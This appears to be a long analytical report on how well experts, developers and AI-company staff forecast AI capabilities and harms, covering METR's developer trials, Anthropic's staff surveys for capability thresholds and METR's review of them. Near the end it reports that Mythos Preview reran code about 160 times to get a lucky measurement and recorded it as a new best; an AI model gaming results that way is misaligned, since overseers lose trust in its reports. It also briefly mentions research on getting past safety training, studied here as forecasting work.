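Trends in test results have been easier to check, and they quickly went out of date. AISI measures the length of hacking tasks, in human working time, that models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8 times a year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or 5.9 times a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI didn't offer either trend as a prediction, but anyone who had used the first to plan a year ahead would have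 badly underestimated progress within months. The AI Digest forecasters' predictions for Cybench had also been too low.

Forecasters have so far had less trouble predicting actual attacks. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025), 67 people estimated the chance that a state would use AI to disrupt critical infrastructure in a G20 country before July 2026. Even a two-hour outage or losses of more than $1 million could count. Their final forecast was 4%, and no such attack was found. This gives an excellent Brier score of 0.0016, but the 4% was the last figure before the question closed, when there was almost no time left for an attack.

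### Between a test score and a disaster

A high score leads to harm only if several other things happen. The model has to be useful to someone outside a test. That person has to want to do harm, get past any safeguards and carry out an attack that works. We know a lot about how well people forecast scores, because results arrive quickly and often, but much less about how well they forecast the later steps. The laboratory trial took eight weeks and still produced only nine complete successes. If the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic is 0.3%, there is a 97% chance of seeing none in ten years. If it is 1.5%, the chance is still 86%, so ten years without one would tell us very little about which figure was right.

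Forecasts of hacking ability start from measurements of current models, and even those are uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that hacking tests can overstate a model's ability if its training included the test data, or understate it if the testers fail to draw out its full ability. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) adds that there is no widely accepted way to evaluate these abilities, and that they are advancing faster than people's ability to measure them.

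Mistakes about capability and mistakes about harm can also cancel out. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 10% chance that a model can help with a certain kind of attack, and a 2% chance of a disaster within a year if it can. Ignoring disasters that would happen without AI, her overall estimate is 0.2%. In fact the model can already help, but the chance of a disaster is only 0.2%. Her overall estimate is right because she was ten times too low about the model and ten times too high about the harm. If she then reads the model's test results and corrects only her first mistake, her estimate rises to 2%, which is ten times too high.

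We don't know how many real experts are like her. The forecasts of the VCT suggest that the first mistake is common. The laboratory trial is some evidence for the second, but it tested only whether beginners could do the work, which is just one step toward a disaster. The second mistake could also go the other way. A trained biologist might get much more out of a model than an undergraduate does, and one such person might be enough to cause a disaster.

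Estimates of harm also depend heavily on how fast AI progresses. In mid-2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance of this by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. An expert who underestimates the chance of rapid progress will therefore underestimate the overall risk, even if she is right about the risk in each case.

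Some of the panel's other forecasts will be easier to check. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both groups think that if such an event happens, there is a one-in-four chance it will come by 2031.

Cybercrime is probably the best place to start building a record of forecast accuracy, because new figures come out every year. Americans reported losses of nearly $21 billion to the FBI in 2025. For 2026, the median expert predicted $25 billion if AI progress is slow through 2030 and $31 billion if it is rapid. The 2026 total should come out long before we know how fast AI progressed through 2030, so at first we won't know which forecast to score. The total also won't show how much of the crime involved AI, but unlike the test scores, it will measure harm.

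## Do people who work with a model judge it accurately?

Most of the forecasts discussed so far were about models that nobody had used yet. People who have worked with an existing model for weeks have an easier judgment to make, and should at least know how much it helps them. Researchers have tested this most carefully with programmers.

### A trial with 16 developers

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

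Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on it. Because the developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, they couldn't save the easy ones for AI. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each.

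METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the answers come to:

| | Time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 minutes |
| Measured time | 119 minutes |

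The developers expected AI to save 24% of their time. After doing about 15 tasks each, they still believed it had saved 20%, but they had taken 19% longer with AI than without it.

The correlation between the time they forecast for a task and the time it took was about 0.6, so they could generally tell long tasks from short ones, but they misjudged AI's effect.

The outside experts were even further off, although they had read a detailed description of the study and METR paid them more for closer guesses. Some of the machine-learning experts worked at leading AI companies. Familiarity seems to have helped the developers a little, but they knew both their projects and the tools, so we can't tell which kind helped.

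Becker and colleagues estimated the slowdown with this equation:

log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + error

Here AI is 1 if the coin flip allowed AI and 0 if not, and the proportional change in time is e^β − 1. A β of about 0.17 gives the 19% slowdown. The equation includes the forecasts because the tasks where AI was allowed happened to be slightly harder. Developers had expected them to take 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the others. Simply comparing average times would have given a slowdown of 34%.

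The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so AI may have slowed the developers only slightly. But even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% time saving they thought they had made.

### Why the developers didn't notice

Each developer did each task only once, either with AI or without it, and never found out how long it would have taken the other way. Comparing averages wouldn't have helped much, because a typical developer did only about eight tasks with AI and seven without. If one person's tasks varied in length as much as the whole set did, the difference between the two averages would typically be off by more than half an hour by chance, while the real effect was about 20 minutes a task.

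This explains why they could miss a slowdown, but not why they thought AI had saved them time. One likely reason is that AI made the work easier. One developer said it "felt like less effort", and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial, so they presumably benefited from it. People who judge how long a task took by how much effort it required could easily think they had finished an easier task faster.

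Screen recordings showed that when developers could use AI, they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing instructions for the AI, waiting for it and checking its output. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time on these tasks, and waiting took another 4%. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then threw the code away and did the work by hand.

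The misjudgement probably contributed to the slowdown. The developers were free not to use the AI, so they could have stopped if they had known it was slowing them down.

More practice with Cursor made no clear difference over the first 50 hours. The one developer with more experience than that seemed to work faster with AI. But after publication, a second developer told METR that he had understated his experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours. He had been slower with AI, and including him cuts the apparent gain for experienced users from about 25% to about zero.

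The trial measured the slowdown in only 16 people, who did short tasks on large, old projects with strict standards. AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best, so newcomers to the same projects might have saved time. Becker and colleagues stress that the trial doesn't show that AI failed to help most developers, or that these developers couldn't have used the same models better.

### The 2026 follow-up

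The slowdown was also measured with early-2025 tools. METR started a second trial with newer tools in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026). The trial had 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers returning from the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI (95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more).

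METR thinks the real savings were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Some people also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took.

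If developers keep some tasks out of a trial, the measured time savings can be much smaller than the real ones. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI would cut six of them to nine hours each and the other four to two hours each, saving 38% overall. If she keeps those four out of the trial, the researchers will measure a saving of 10%.

Something similar may have happened on a smaller scale in the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The participant could accept that AI had slowed them down a few months earlier, but found this much harder to believe of newer models. METR's follow-up suggests that the participant was probably right about the newer models, although the same kind of impression had misled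 people in the trial.

By early 2026, AI may have been saving about 20% of a developer's time, or more. But the developers had already believed in a 20% saving when it was false, so being right later doesn't show that they judged AI accurately.

### What people say about their own productivity

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025. On average, they said they used Claude in 59% of their work and were 50% more productive because of it. They estimated that the figures had been 28% and 20% a year earlier. About one in seven said Claude had more than doubled their productivity.

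The survey can't show how much more productive Claude made Anthropic's staff, since nobody worked without it for comparison. Enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer. About half the responses came from open invitations on the company's internal chat, and the rest came from the 31% who replied out of 207 people the researchers contacted directly. The questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, starts with a question about the respondent's name, so some staff may have been reluctant to tell their employer that its product didn't help. The researchers also asked people to recall their work 12 months earlier, which few could do precisely.

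Anthropic acknowledged these problems but thought the answers were plausible. When its engineers adopted Claude Code, the company's programming tool, each completed 67% more code changes per day. That is a useful check, although engineers can also raise this number by splitting their changes into smaller ones. Anthropic also pointed out that its staff tended not to give Claude the kinds of task that had slowed METR's developers, such as those that need a lot of unwritten knowledge about the code. This may have helped, but METR's developers could also choose when to use AI, and they still chose badly.

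There is now better evidence that output actually rose. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, followed the same employees over time and found that they produced more as they adopted new AI tools. The increase therefore can't be explained by the most productive people adopting the tools first. But people may take up a new tool just when they have a lot of work that suits it, and more output isn't always more useful.

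METR (2026) tried to separate speed from usefulness in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but to produce only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question. For example, a researcher who uses AI to build a chart page in one hour instead of ten has worked ten times as fast, but if the page is worth only an hour of her time, she has gained nothing. Such work is common; Anthropic's staff estimated that they wouldn't have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without Claude.

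METR's own employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR suspects that they lowered their answers because they knew about the 2025 trial, but they may have lowered them too far, or their work may suit AI less well. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see the finished work of only two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated.

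Nobody knows how much surveys like these overstate the gains. As far as METR knew, its 2025 trial was the only study that had compared people's estimates with a measured effect on the same people. The same uncertainty applies to later claims, such as the roughly fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported from Mythos Preview.

### Judging a model by a few answers

Judging what a model can do raises a different problem, because people have to generalise from the answers they have seen. If a colleague can solve a hard calculus problem, we can safely assume that she can add. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied whether this reasoning works for AI.

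Vafa and colleagues asked participants to estimate the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, then showed them its answer to a different question and let them change their estimate. They collected 18,972 of these judgements, on topics ranging from law to logic puzzles. For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimates. When they did, their changes were consistent enough for a small language model to predict. It predicted a 46% chance of a change after a wrong answer, compared with 32% after a right one.

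People's reasoning often failed because language models have less predictable combinations of abilities than people do. For example, Meta's Llama-2 solved an economics problem but failed at basic arithmetic. It also kept track of the players' positions in one football puzzle but failed an almost identical one. In both cases, people who saw the right answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

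A more capable model can therefore give worse results in practice. Suppose one model can do arithmetic and nothing else. Its user soon learns this and gives it only arithmetic, so all its answers are right. Another model can do arithmetic and advanced calculus, but not elementary calculus. Its user sees it solve an advanced problem and assumes it can do elementary ones too. The user then gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, and a third of its answers are wrong.

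To compare real models, Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's expectations matched each model's answers:

score = *y* × *b* + α × (1 − *y*) × (1 − *b*)

Here *y* is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, *b* is the probability people give that the model will answer correctly, and α is the weight on the model's mistakes. An α of 1 suits someone who will use a model that is more likely right than wrong, and an α of 99 suits someone who needs to be 99% sure. The researchers then rescaled the average score to run from 0 to 1.

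When α, the weight given to mistakes, was 1, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored highest of eight models, at 0.57, and a small model called Alpaca scored lowest, at 0.47. When α was 99, Alpaca scored highest, at 0.392, and GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

That difference is tiny, though, and the scores are more worrying. With α at 99, nearly all the weight falls on the questions a model got wrong, so a score of 0.38 means that people gave the model roughly a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly. This figure was about the same for every model.

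The participants saw only one answer at a time, while someone who uses a model at work may have seen thousands. Experienced users should therefore do better on familiar tasks. They still have to generalise to tasks they have never given the model, which for most people include all dangerous tasks.

### The tasks that users never try

Even thousands of a model's answers can mislead a user if they come from a narrow set of tasks. Anthropic's staff mostly gave Claude work that was easy to check, unimportant or boring, and kept high-level design for themselves. More than half said they could fully hand over at most 20% of their work. People who never give a model their hardest problems won't see whether it can solve them.

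As AI does more of the work, users may also see a smaller share of what it does. According to Wilmers and colleagues, by August 2026 Anthropic's AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents wrote.

Users also rarely try to find the most that a model can do, which may require many attempts at the same problem, a way of picking the best one, special tools or extra training. The developers in METR's study mostly used Cursor in the ordinary way, which gets only a few thousand words from a model at a time. Becker and colleagues had early evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do more when it worked alone as an agent. On several of the same projects, it could often write the core of a solution, though it typically left out important tests and documentation. A developer who had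 just rejected most of its suggestions might not have guessed this.

### Can AI researchers predict research results?

AI researchers might be expected to do better on questions about AI research. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested this by asking which of two ideas from published papers, such as two methods for getting past a model's safety training, had worked better in experiments.

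The study recruited 25 experts on language models, most of whom had published on the topic they were judging. Five experts judged each of 45 pairs, spending about nine minutes per pair, and the majority was right 48.9% of the time, no better than guessing. An AI system built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which could also search older papers, was right 64.4% of the time.

The system got 29 pairs right and the experts got 22, so the gap could easily be luck. The stronger finding is that the experts showed no sign of being able to do the task. Individual experts sided with the majority 75% of the time, not much more than the 69% expected from five people flipping coins. The experts picked winners without giving probabilities, so we can't tell from the study whether they knew they were guessing.

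The study also shows that an ordinary test can underrate a model. On the full set of 1,585 pairs, GPT-4.1 scored about 52% before extra training, and other leading models did no better than guessing. After Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs, it scored 77%. Someone who had tried only the standard model would reasonably have concluded that it couldn't predict research results, and would have underestimated what it could do after extra training. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) similarly reports that small trained models matched or beat leading general ones.

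The training may have revealed an existing ability or created a new one. GPT-3.5, an older model, improved only from 45% to 54% when trained on the same data, which suggests that GPT-4.1 already had much of the ability before the training. The distinction may not matter much for safety, because anyone who can train the model further could get the same result.

### Anthropic's staff and the American public

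Anthropic's employees have far more hands-on use and inside access than most people. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, compared their views with those of US adults. A Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the sample sizes as 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults, surveyed in August 2026. It reports that the two groups had similar views of what AI could already do, but they expected very different things by 2030:

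| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own working hours that AI could cover by 2030 (people with jobs) | 28% | 75% |
| Think AI could handle four-fifths or more of their present job by 2030 (people with jobs) | 5% | More than half |

Among people who used AI at work, 59% of staff said a task suited to AI took a quarter of the usual time or less, compared with 26% of US adults. The researchers think the two groups have different expectations mainly because they have had different experiences with AI. The groups don't seem to disagree much about economics, since in both, the people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment.

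It is hard to know how much of the gap comes from experience. Many staff write software, which AI does especially well, and some can use models that the public hasn't seen. People who expect fast progress may also be more likely to join an AI company, and employees have a financial interest in the company's success.

Nobody can fully score these forecasts until 2030. The Navier–Stokes solution in September, a month after the survey, made the staff's view of scientific discovery look more plausible, although there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics. For now, the survey shows that people closer to AI expect more from it, but not that being closer makes their expectations more accurate.

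### When users overrate a model and when they underrate it

People are most likely to overrate a model when they judge how much it has helped them. They don't know how long the work would have taken without it, and they may mistake less effort for less time. But in the laboratory trial with beginners, people with access to AI became less convinced over the weeks that it was helping, perhaps because failed experiments are much harder to overlook than half an hour of lost time.

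People are more likely to underrate a model when they judge the most it could do. Someone who has used it only with ordinary tools, or gave up after one failure, has seen little of what it can do at its best. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence from METR's trial. Wen and colleagues showed that a standard test missed an ability of GPT-4.1, but they didn't ask users what they thought the model could do. METR's follow-up suggests that an impression can also go out of date within months.

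The same engineer can overestimate how much a model helps her and underestimate what it can do. She may think it saves her a day a week when it saves her an hour, and also think it could never run a project alone, when it could with better tools and many attempts. These errors don't cancel out, because they concern different questions. If her employer uses her estimate of time saved to judge how fast AI is speeding up research, the result will be too high. The employer may also add safeguards too late if it relies on her view of what the model can do alone to decide whether it has reached a capability threshold.

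## How AI developers have surveyed their own staff

Anthropic has surveyed its staff about at least four new models since May 2025 to help decide whether each model had reached a capability threshold. It publishes the results in its system cards, which are long reports about its models, so these surveys are the best-documented examples of an AI developer relying on its employees' opinions.

The first three surveys were about the same threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic had promised that once a model reached this threshold, the company would explain how it had dealt with the most pressing risks from the model pursuing harmful goals of its own.

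| Model | Published | Staff asked | Thought it could replace a junior researcher | Typical self-reported productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 4 | None | Not published |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 18 | None | 2 times normal |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 5 at first; none after follow-up, according to Anthropic | 2 times normal |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 18 | 1, while 4 gave it a 50% chance within three months | About 4 times normal |

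(The last column gives medians for the Opus models and a geometric mean for Mythos Preview.)

### The first two surveys

In Anthropic's first survey, four people each spent more than two hours testing Claude Opus 4 on their own research tasks and took notes on its strengths and weaknesses. Afterward, none of them thought it could completely automate a junior machine-learning researcher. Their answers mattered little, because the model was also well below the threshold on most of the company's automated tests.

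Anthropic decided in advance that it would rule the threshold out if fewer than half of the participants thought the model could already do a junior researcher's whole job and their median estimate of its productivity boost was below threefold. Setting a rule in advance stops a company from deciding what counts as a reassuring answer after it has seen the answers. But this rule was lenient, because in a survey of 18 people, Anthropic could still have ruled the threshold out if eight had said the model could do the job.

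For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic kept the question and the rule but recruited mostly from the 30 employees who used Claude Code the most. None of the 18 participants thought the model had reached the threshold, although two called it a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, with caveats. The median participant reported a 100% gain in productivity, or a doubling, which was within the limit. The mean gain was 220%, or slightly more than a tripling, so a rule based on the mean would have given the opposite result.

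This survey mattered more than the first because the tests were becoming less able to rule out that a model had reached the threshold. On one set of research tasks, a score below 0.6 would have ruled this out, and Opus 4.5 scored 0.604.

### Five people who changed their answers

In February 2026, Anthropic surveyed 16 people, this time deliberately including staff from general research channels and maintenance roles instead of only heavy users. It now asked whether the model was more likely than not to become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software around the model). Anthropic also dropped its fixed rule, saying only that it would expect many positive answers, from most or all parts of its research, if a model had reached the threshold.

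Anthropic explained that heavy users may do work that is unusually easy to automate, which could skew their answers. It also acknowledged that people need a lot of experience with a model to have an informed opinion of it. Both points are reasonable, but changing the sample made the surveys impossible to compare. The mean productivity gain fell from 220% for Opus 4.5 to 152% for Opus 4.6, even though the newer model was better in almost every respect.

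Eleven of the 16 said at first that a replacement within three months was unlikely. Three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job. Several of these five had given other answers that were inconsistent with this, such as that the model probably couldn't handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection.

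Anthropic had reason to check the answers. Two experts in SaferAI's small trial also misread their question, and it is inconsistent to think that a model can't manage a week's work but could replace a colleague. However, Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers implied more risk, so the follow-up could lower the number of positive answers but not raise it. It would have missed anyone who answered "unlikely" because they were thinking of a senior researcher's job.

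One of the five never gave the answer that Anthropic reported. Anthropic wrote in its February risk report that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR (2026) objected in its original review that this counted a missing answer as a negative one. Anthropic told METR that the person "was clearly answering something different", which may well be true, but the person still did not say no. METR proposed the more accurate wording that one participant did not directly answer and the other 15 put the chance below 50% after follow-up.

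METR also published an updated review, assuming that Anthropic would correct this. METR expected a second, smaller correction because the survey had asked about "modest" improvements to scaffolding, but the risk report left out "modest", which made the result sound slightly stronger than it was.

That word mattered because, as Anthropic noted elsewhere in the system card, some participants thought Opus 4.6 could already do the job if it had sufficiently powerful tools. A test of speeding up code gave some evidence for their view. The model's best result was a 190-fold speed-up with Anthropic's standard tools and a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental set. People who had used the model only with ordinary tools hadn't seen this.

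### METR's other criticisms

METR rated each problem it found as minor, significant or critical. It found no critical problems. It rated two of the survey's problems as significant, meaning that each raised real doubt about one of Anthropic's claims but didn't change METR's view of the main conclusion.

The first was that the lowest answer anyone could give was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought the chance was 1% had to choose the same answer as someone who thought it was 45%. If all 16 respondents had put it at 40%, Anthropic could still have truthfully reported that none of them thought the model was likely to qualify. The company was using the survey to support its conclusion that the risk was very low, and few people would find a 40% chance of reaching a threshold reassuring.

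Second, METR doubted that staff are calibrated about AI's effect on their own work, citing its trial with 16 developers. The trial is a fair reason for doubt but not a direct test, because those developers misjudged how much time AI saved them, while Anthropic's staff had to judge whether a model could do a whole job.

METR thought the survey's wording might also have encouraged reassuring answers. The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey"; ASL-4 is a stricter set of safeguards. It opened with a statement in bold that employees' answers would be a main input into deciding whether those safeguards were needed. The most important question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". An employee could easily tell which answer the company expected and which would make more work for colleagues.

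METR rated the wording, the follow-up conversations and the small sample as minor problems. It had seen only summaries of the conversations, but found no reason in them to think anyone had put strong pressure on the five. The rating for the follow-up seems too generous, because the conversations turned a result of five out of 16 into none out of 16. That probably changed how the survey looked more than any other choice Anthropic made.

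Some of METR's criticisms would apply even to a perfect survey. AI could dramatically speed up research without replacing anyone completely, for example if it ran and analysed every experiment while people only chose the direction. Asking whether a model can replace a junior researcher could miss that speedup. Anthropic had also treated AI research as an early warning for other fields, such as weapons development, on the assumption that models would learn to automate AI research first. METR thought the assumption was probably right but wanted to see an argument for it.

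METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests and the model's months in public use. It also found some private information from Anthropic useful, including examples of the model's mistakes. But METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original risk report. The conclusion therefore appears to be correct, but the public was given inadequate evidence for it.

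The review was not fully independent. METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement and disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and it let METR say publicly from the start that a review was under way, which would have made a veto embarrassing.

The survey also had less effect on Anthropic's safeguards than the criticism might suggest. After Opus 4.5, the company promised that for every more capable frontier model, it would write the report required at the threshold, whether or not the model had reached that threshold. Anthropic said it did this to avoid depending on "difficult and subjective assessments" of what a model can do. A mistaken survey would have misled readers about the risk, but the company would still have had to write the report.

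### What "none of 16" can establish

Even if all 16 people had clearly said no, quite a few of their colleagues could still have disagreed. If a share *p* of all staff would say yes, and Anthropic picks 16 people at random, the chance that none of them says yes is:

(1 − *p*)^16

A result of none out of 16 is compatible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, with up to about 17% of staff believing that the model qualifies, because at that share the chance of getting no yes answers falls to 5%. The upper limit is about 53% for the four people who tested Opus 4 and 15% for the 18 who tested Opus 4.5. If Anthropic had used the first answers about Opus 4.6, its best estimate would have been 31% of staff, with a 95% range of about 11% to 59%.

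These figures assume a random sample, which Anthropic didn't have. It chose heavy users for one survey and deliberately picked people from a mix of roles for another, so the true uncertainty is larger.

The 17% is also a limit on the share of people who think the model can do the job, not on the probability that it can. Even if Anthropic surveyed every employee and none said yes, they could all be wrong for the same reason.

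A made-up example shows how much it matters whether people's errors are independent. Before the survey, the model has a 10% chance of qualifying. If it doesn't qualify, everyone says no, and if it does, each person has a 50% chance of noticing. If they notice or miss it independently, 16 negative answers reduce the chance that the model qualifies to less than one in 500,000. But if there is a 30% chance that they would all miss a qualifying model, perhaps because they all use the same ordinary tools, the chance that it qualifies falls only to about 3%. Asking more people would not reduce it further.

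### Mythos Preview

By April 2026, Anthropic had replaced the threshold. According to the system card for Mythos Preview, a model now had to be able to substitute for all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or to dramatically speed up AI progress. The survey still asked about an entry-level researcher, so a positive answer no longer meant the model had reached the threshold. This made the less reassuring results easier to accept.

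One of the 18 participants thought the company already had a drop-in replacement, and four thought there was a 50% chance it would have one within three months of work on scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it talked to the participants, as they had for Opus 4.6, but it didn't talk to them this time. METR had sent Anthropic a draft list of its criticisms two weeks before the card came out. Anthropic hasn't said whether that influenced its decision not to talk to the participants.

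Leaving the answers unchanged was an improvement, because readers could see what people had said. But Anthropic had little basis for predicting that the numbers would fall. They fell the first time partly because the company questioned only the people who had said yes. If it had questioned all 16, some of the other 11 might have changed their answers to yes.

Mythos Preview would probably have failed the rule that Anthropic used in 2025. That rule required a median productivity boost below threefold, but technical staff reported an average boost of about fourfold with the model, compared with having no AI. Anthropic published a geometric mean, which is usually close to the median for estimates of this kind. Failing the rule would have meant only that Anthropic could no longer use the survey to rule out that the model had reached the old threshold.

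The participants' comments may be more useful than their votes. In all three larger surveys, staff said that the models had a poor sense of wider goals or the organisation's priorities. They also said that the two later models struggled with week-long, ambiguous projects and lacked "taste", for example by failing to find simple solutions. A colleague or an outside tester can check complaints like these by giving the model a week-long project.

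Anthropic published several examples of such failures. While trying to make a program faster, Mythos Preview ran about 160 more experiments, mostly rerunning the same code to get a lucky measurement, and then recorded one as a new best. In another case, it gave two confident but contradictory answers to a question it could have settled with a single test.

However, Anthropic picked these examples from internal reports of problems to illustrate the model's limits, so they don't show how often it fails. An outside tester found that the same model could rediscover four of the five key insights behind an unpublished piece of machine-learning research. The tester estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to do the same.

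### Claims that shrank on inspection

In the first weeks after Anthropic's staff got access to Mythos Preview, some of them said it had made a major research contribution on its own. Anthropic followed up each claim and found that every contribution was real, but smaller than people had first thought or of a different kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. In other cases, it became less clear who deserved the credit once the company had reconstructed the full sequence of events.

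This is some of the best evidence about staff judgement in any of the surveys, because somebody compared what people said with what happened. It suggests that employees can be too impressed by a new model, even with more inside access than almost anyone else.

But Anthropic acknowledged that it had focused on positive claims, which biases the result. If AI was mainly responsible for ten of 100 projects, staff might credit it with the correct total of ten but be wrong about five of them and overlook five others. A company that checks only the ten claims will reject five and miss the five that staff overlooked. It will conclude that staff exaggerate by a factor of two, and its corrected total will be half the true number.

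To find out whether staff exaggerate, Anthropic would also have to investigate some projects in which people thought the model had contributed little. As in the follow-up conversations about Opus 4.6, the company checked only the answers that suggested greater capability. Each check was sensible in itself, but together they made the models look less capable than an even-handed check might have.

### From productivity to the pace of research

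Mythos Preview would have crossed the new threshold if it had more than doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic argued that a fourfold gain in productivity doesn't do this, because research also needs computing power to test ideas at scale. The company estimated that AI was speeding up its progress by a factor of less than two, and that a doubling would require about a fortyfold gain in productivity.

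Anthropic didn't publish its formula, but a simple version would be:

pace of progress = (productivity gain)^*e*

Here *e* measures how strongly progress depends on researchers' output. Anthropic's fortyfold figure implies a value of about 0.19. Higher values lead to very different conclusions:

| Value of *e* | Speed-up from a fourfold gain | Gain needed to double the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 1.3 times | About 40 times |
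| 0.33 | 1.6 times | 8 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 4 times |

If *e* were 0.5, the gain that staff reported would have been just enough to double the pace of progress, so Anthropic's conclusion depended at least as much on its estimate of *e* as on the survey. If staff overstated their gains, as the developers in METR's study did, the true speed-up was smaller and Anthropic's conclusion is more likely to be right.

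Some evidence for large gains comes from measured output rather than opinion. In the second quarter of 2026, people at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), writing for METR, inferred from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming that the code was as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree. Anthropic called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain, according to The State of AI. Kwa's estimate is compatible with the fourfold gain that staff reported, but also with much smaller and larger gains.

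By August, Anthropic had moved closer to the threshold. In a new risk report, it said that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to a news story on the investment site Webull. It rated the risk from automated research as low, compared with very low in February, and was less confident because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. Calibration matters much more here than it did for Opus 4, when the best estimate was so far below the threshold that a moderate error made no difference. The same error could now decide whether the company adds safeguards.

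In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have asked for an external review but hadn't. METR did examine the pace of Anthropic's research in October, but its finding that progress had sped up came from test scores, not from a survey.

### Other developers

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports count how often its agents complete tasks that researchers give them. Google has an internal figure for the length of task its models can do, which Naam compared with benchmark results. Neither figure depends on asking employees whether a model could replace a colleague.

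Counting completed tasks avoids leading questions and selective follow-up, but staff still have to choose the tasks, estimate how long a person would need and decide whether the agent succeeded. The count is also less informative about the threshold itself, because somebody still has to judge how close completing a given share of the tasks is to doing a researcher's whole job.

Anthropic's surveys have attracted more criticism partly because the company published enough detail to criticise. Readers know about the five people who changed their answers because Anthropic put the original numbers in its system card. A developer that asks a few senior researchers in private and announces only its conclusion could have the same problems without outsiders finding out.

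### The European forecasting duty

Developers can use the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories that develop the most capable models must define tiers of risk, which work much like capability thresholds, and estimate when they will have a model that goes beyond the highest tier any of their models has already reached.

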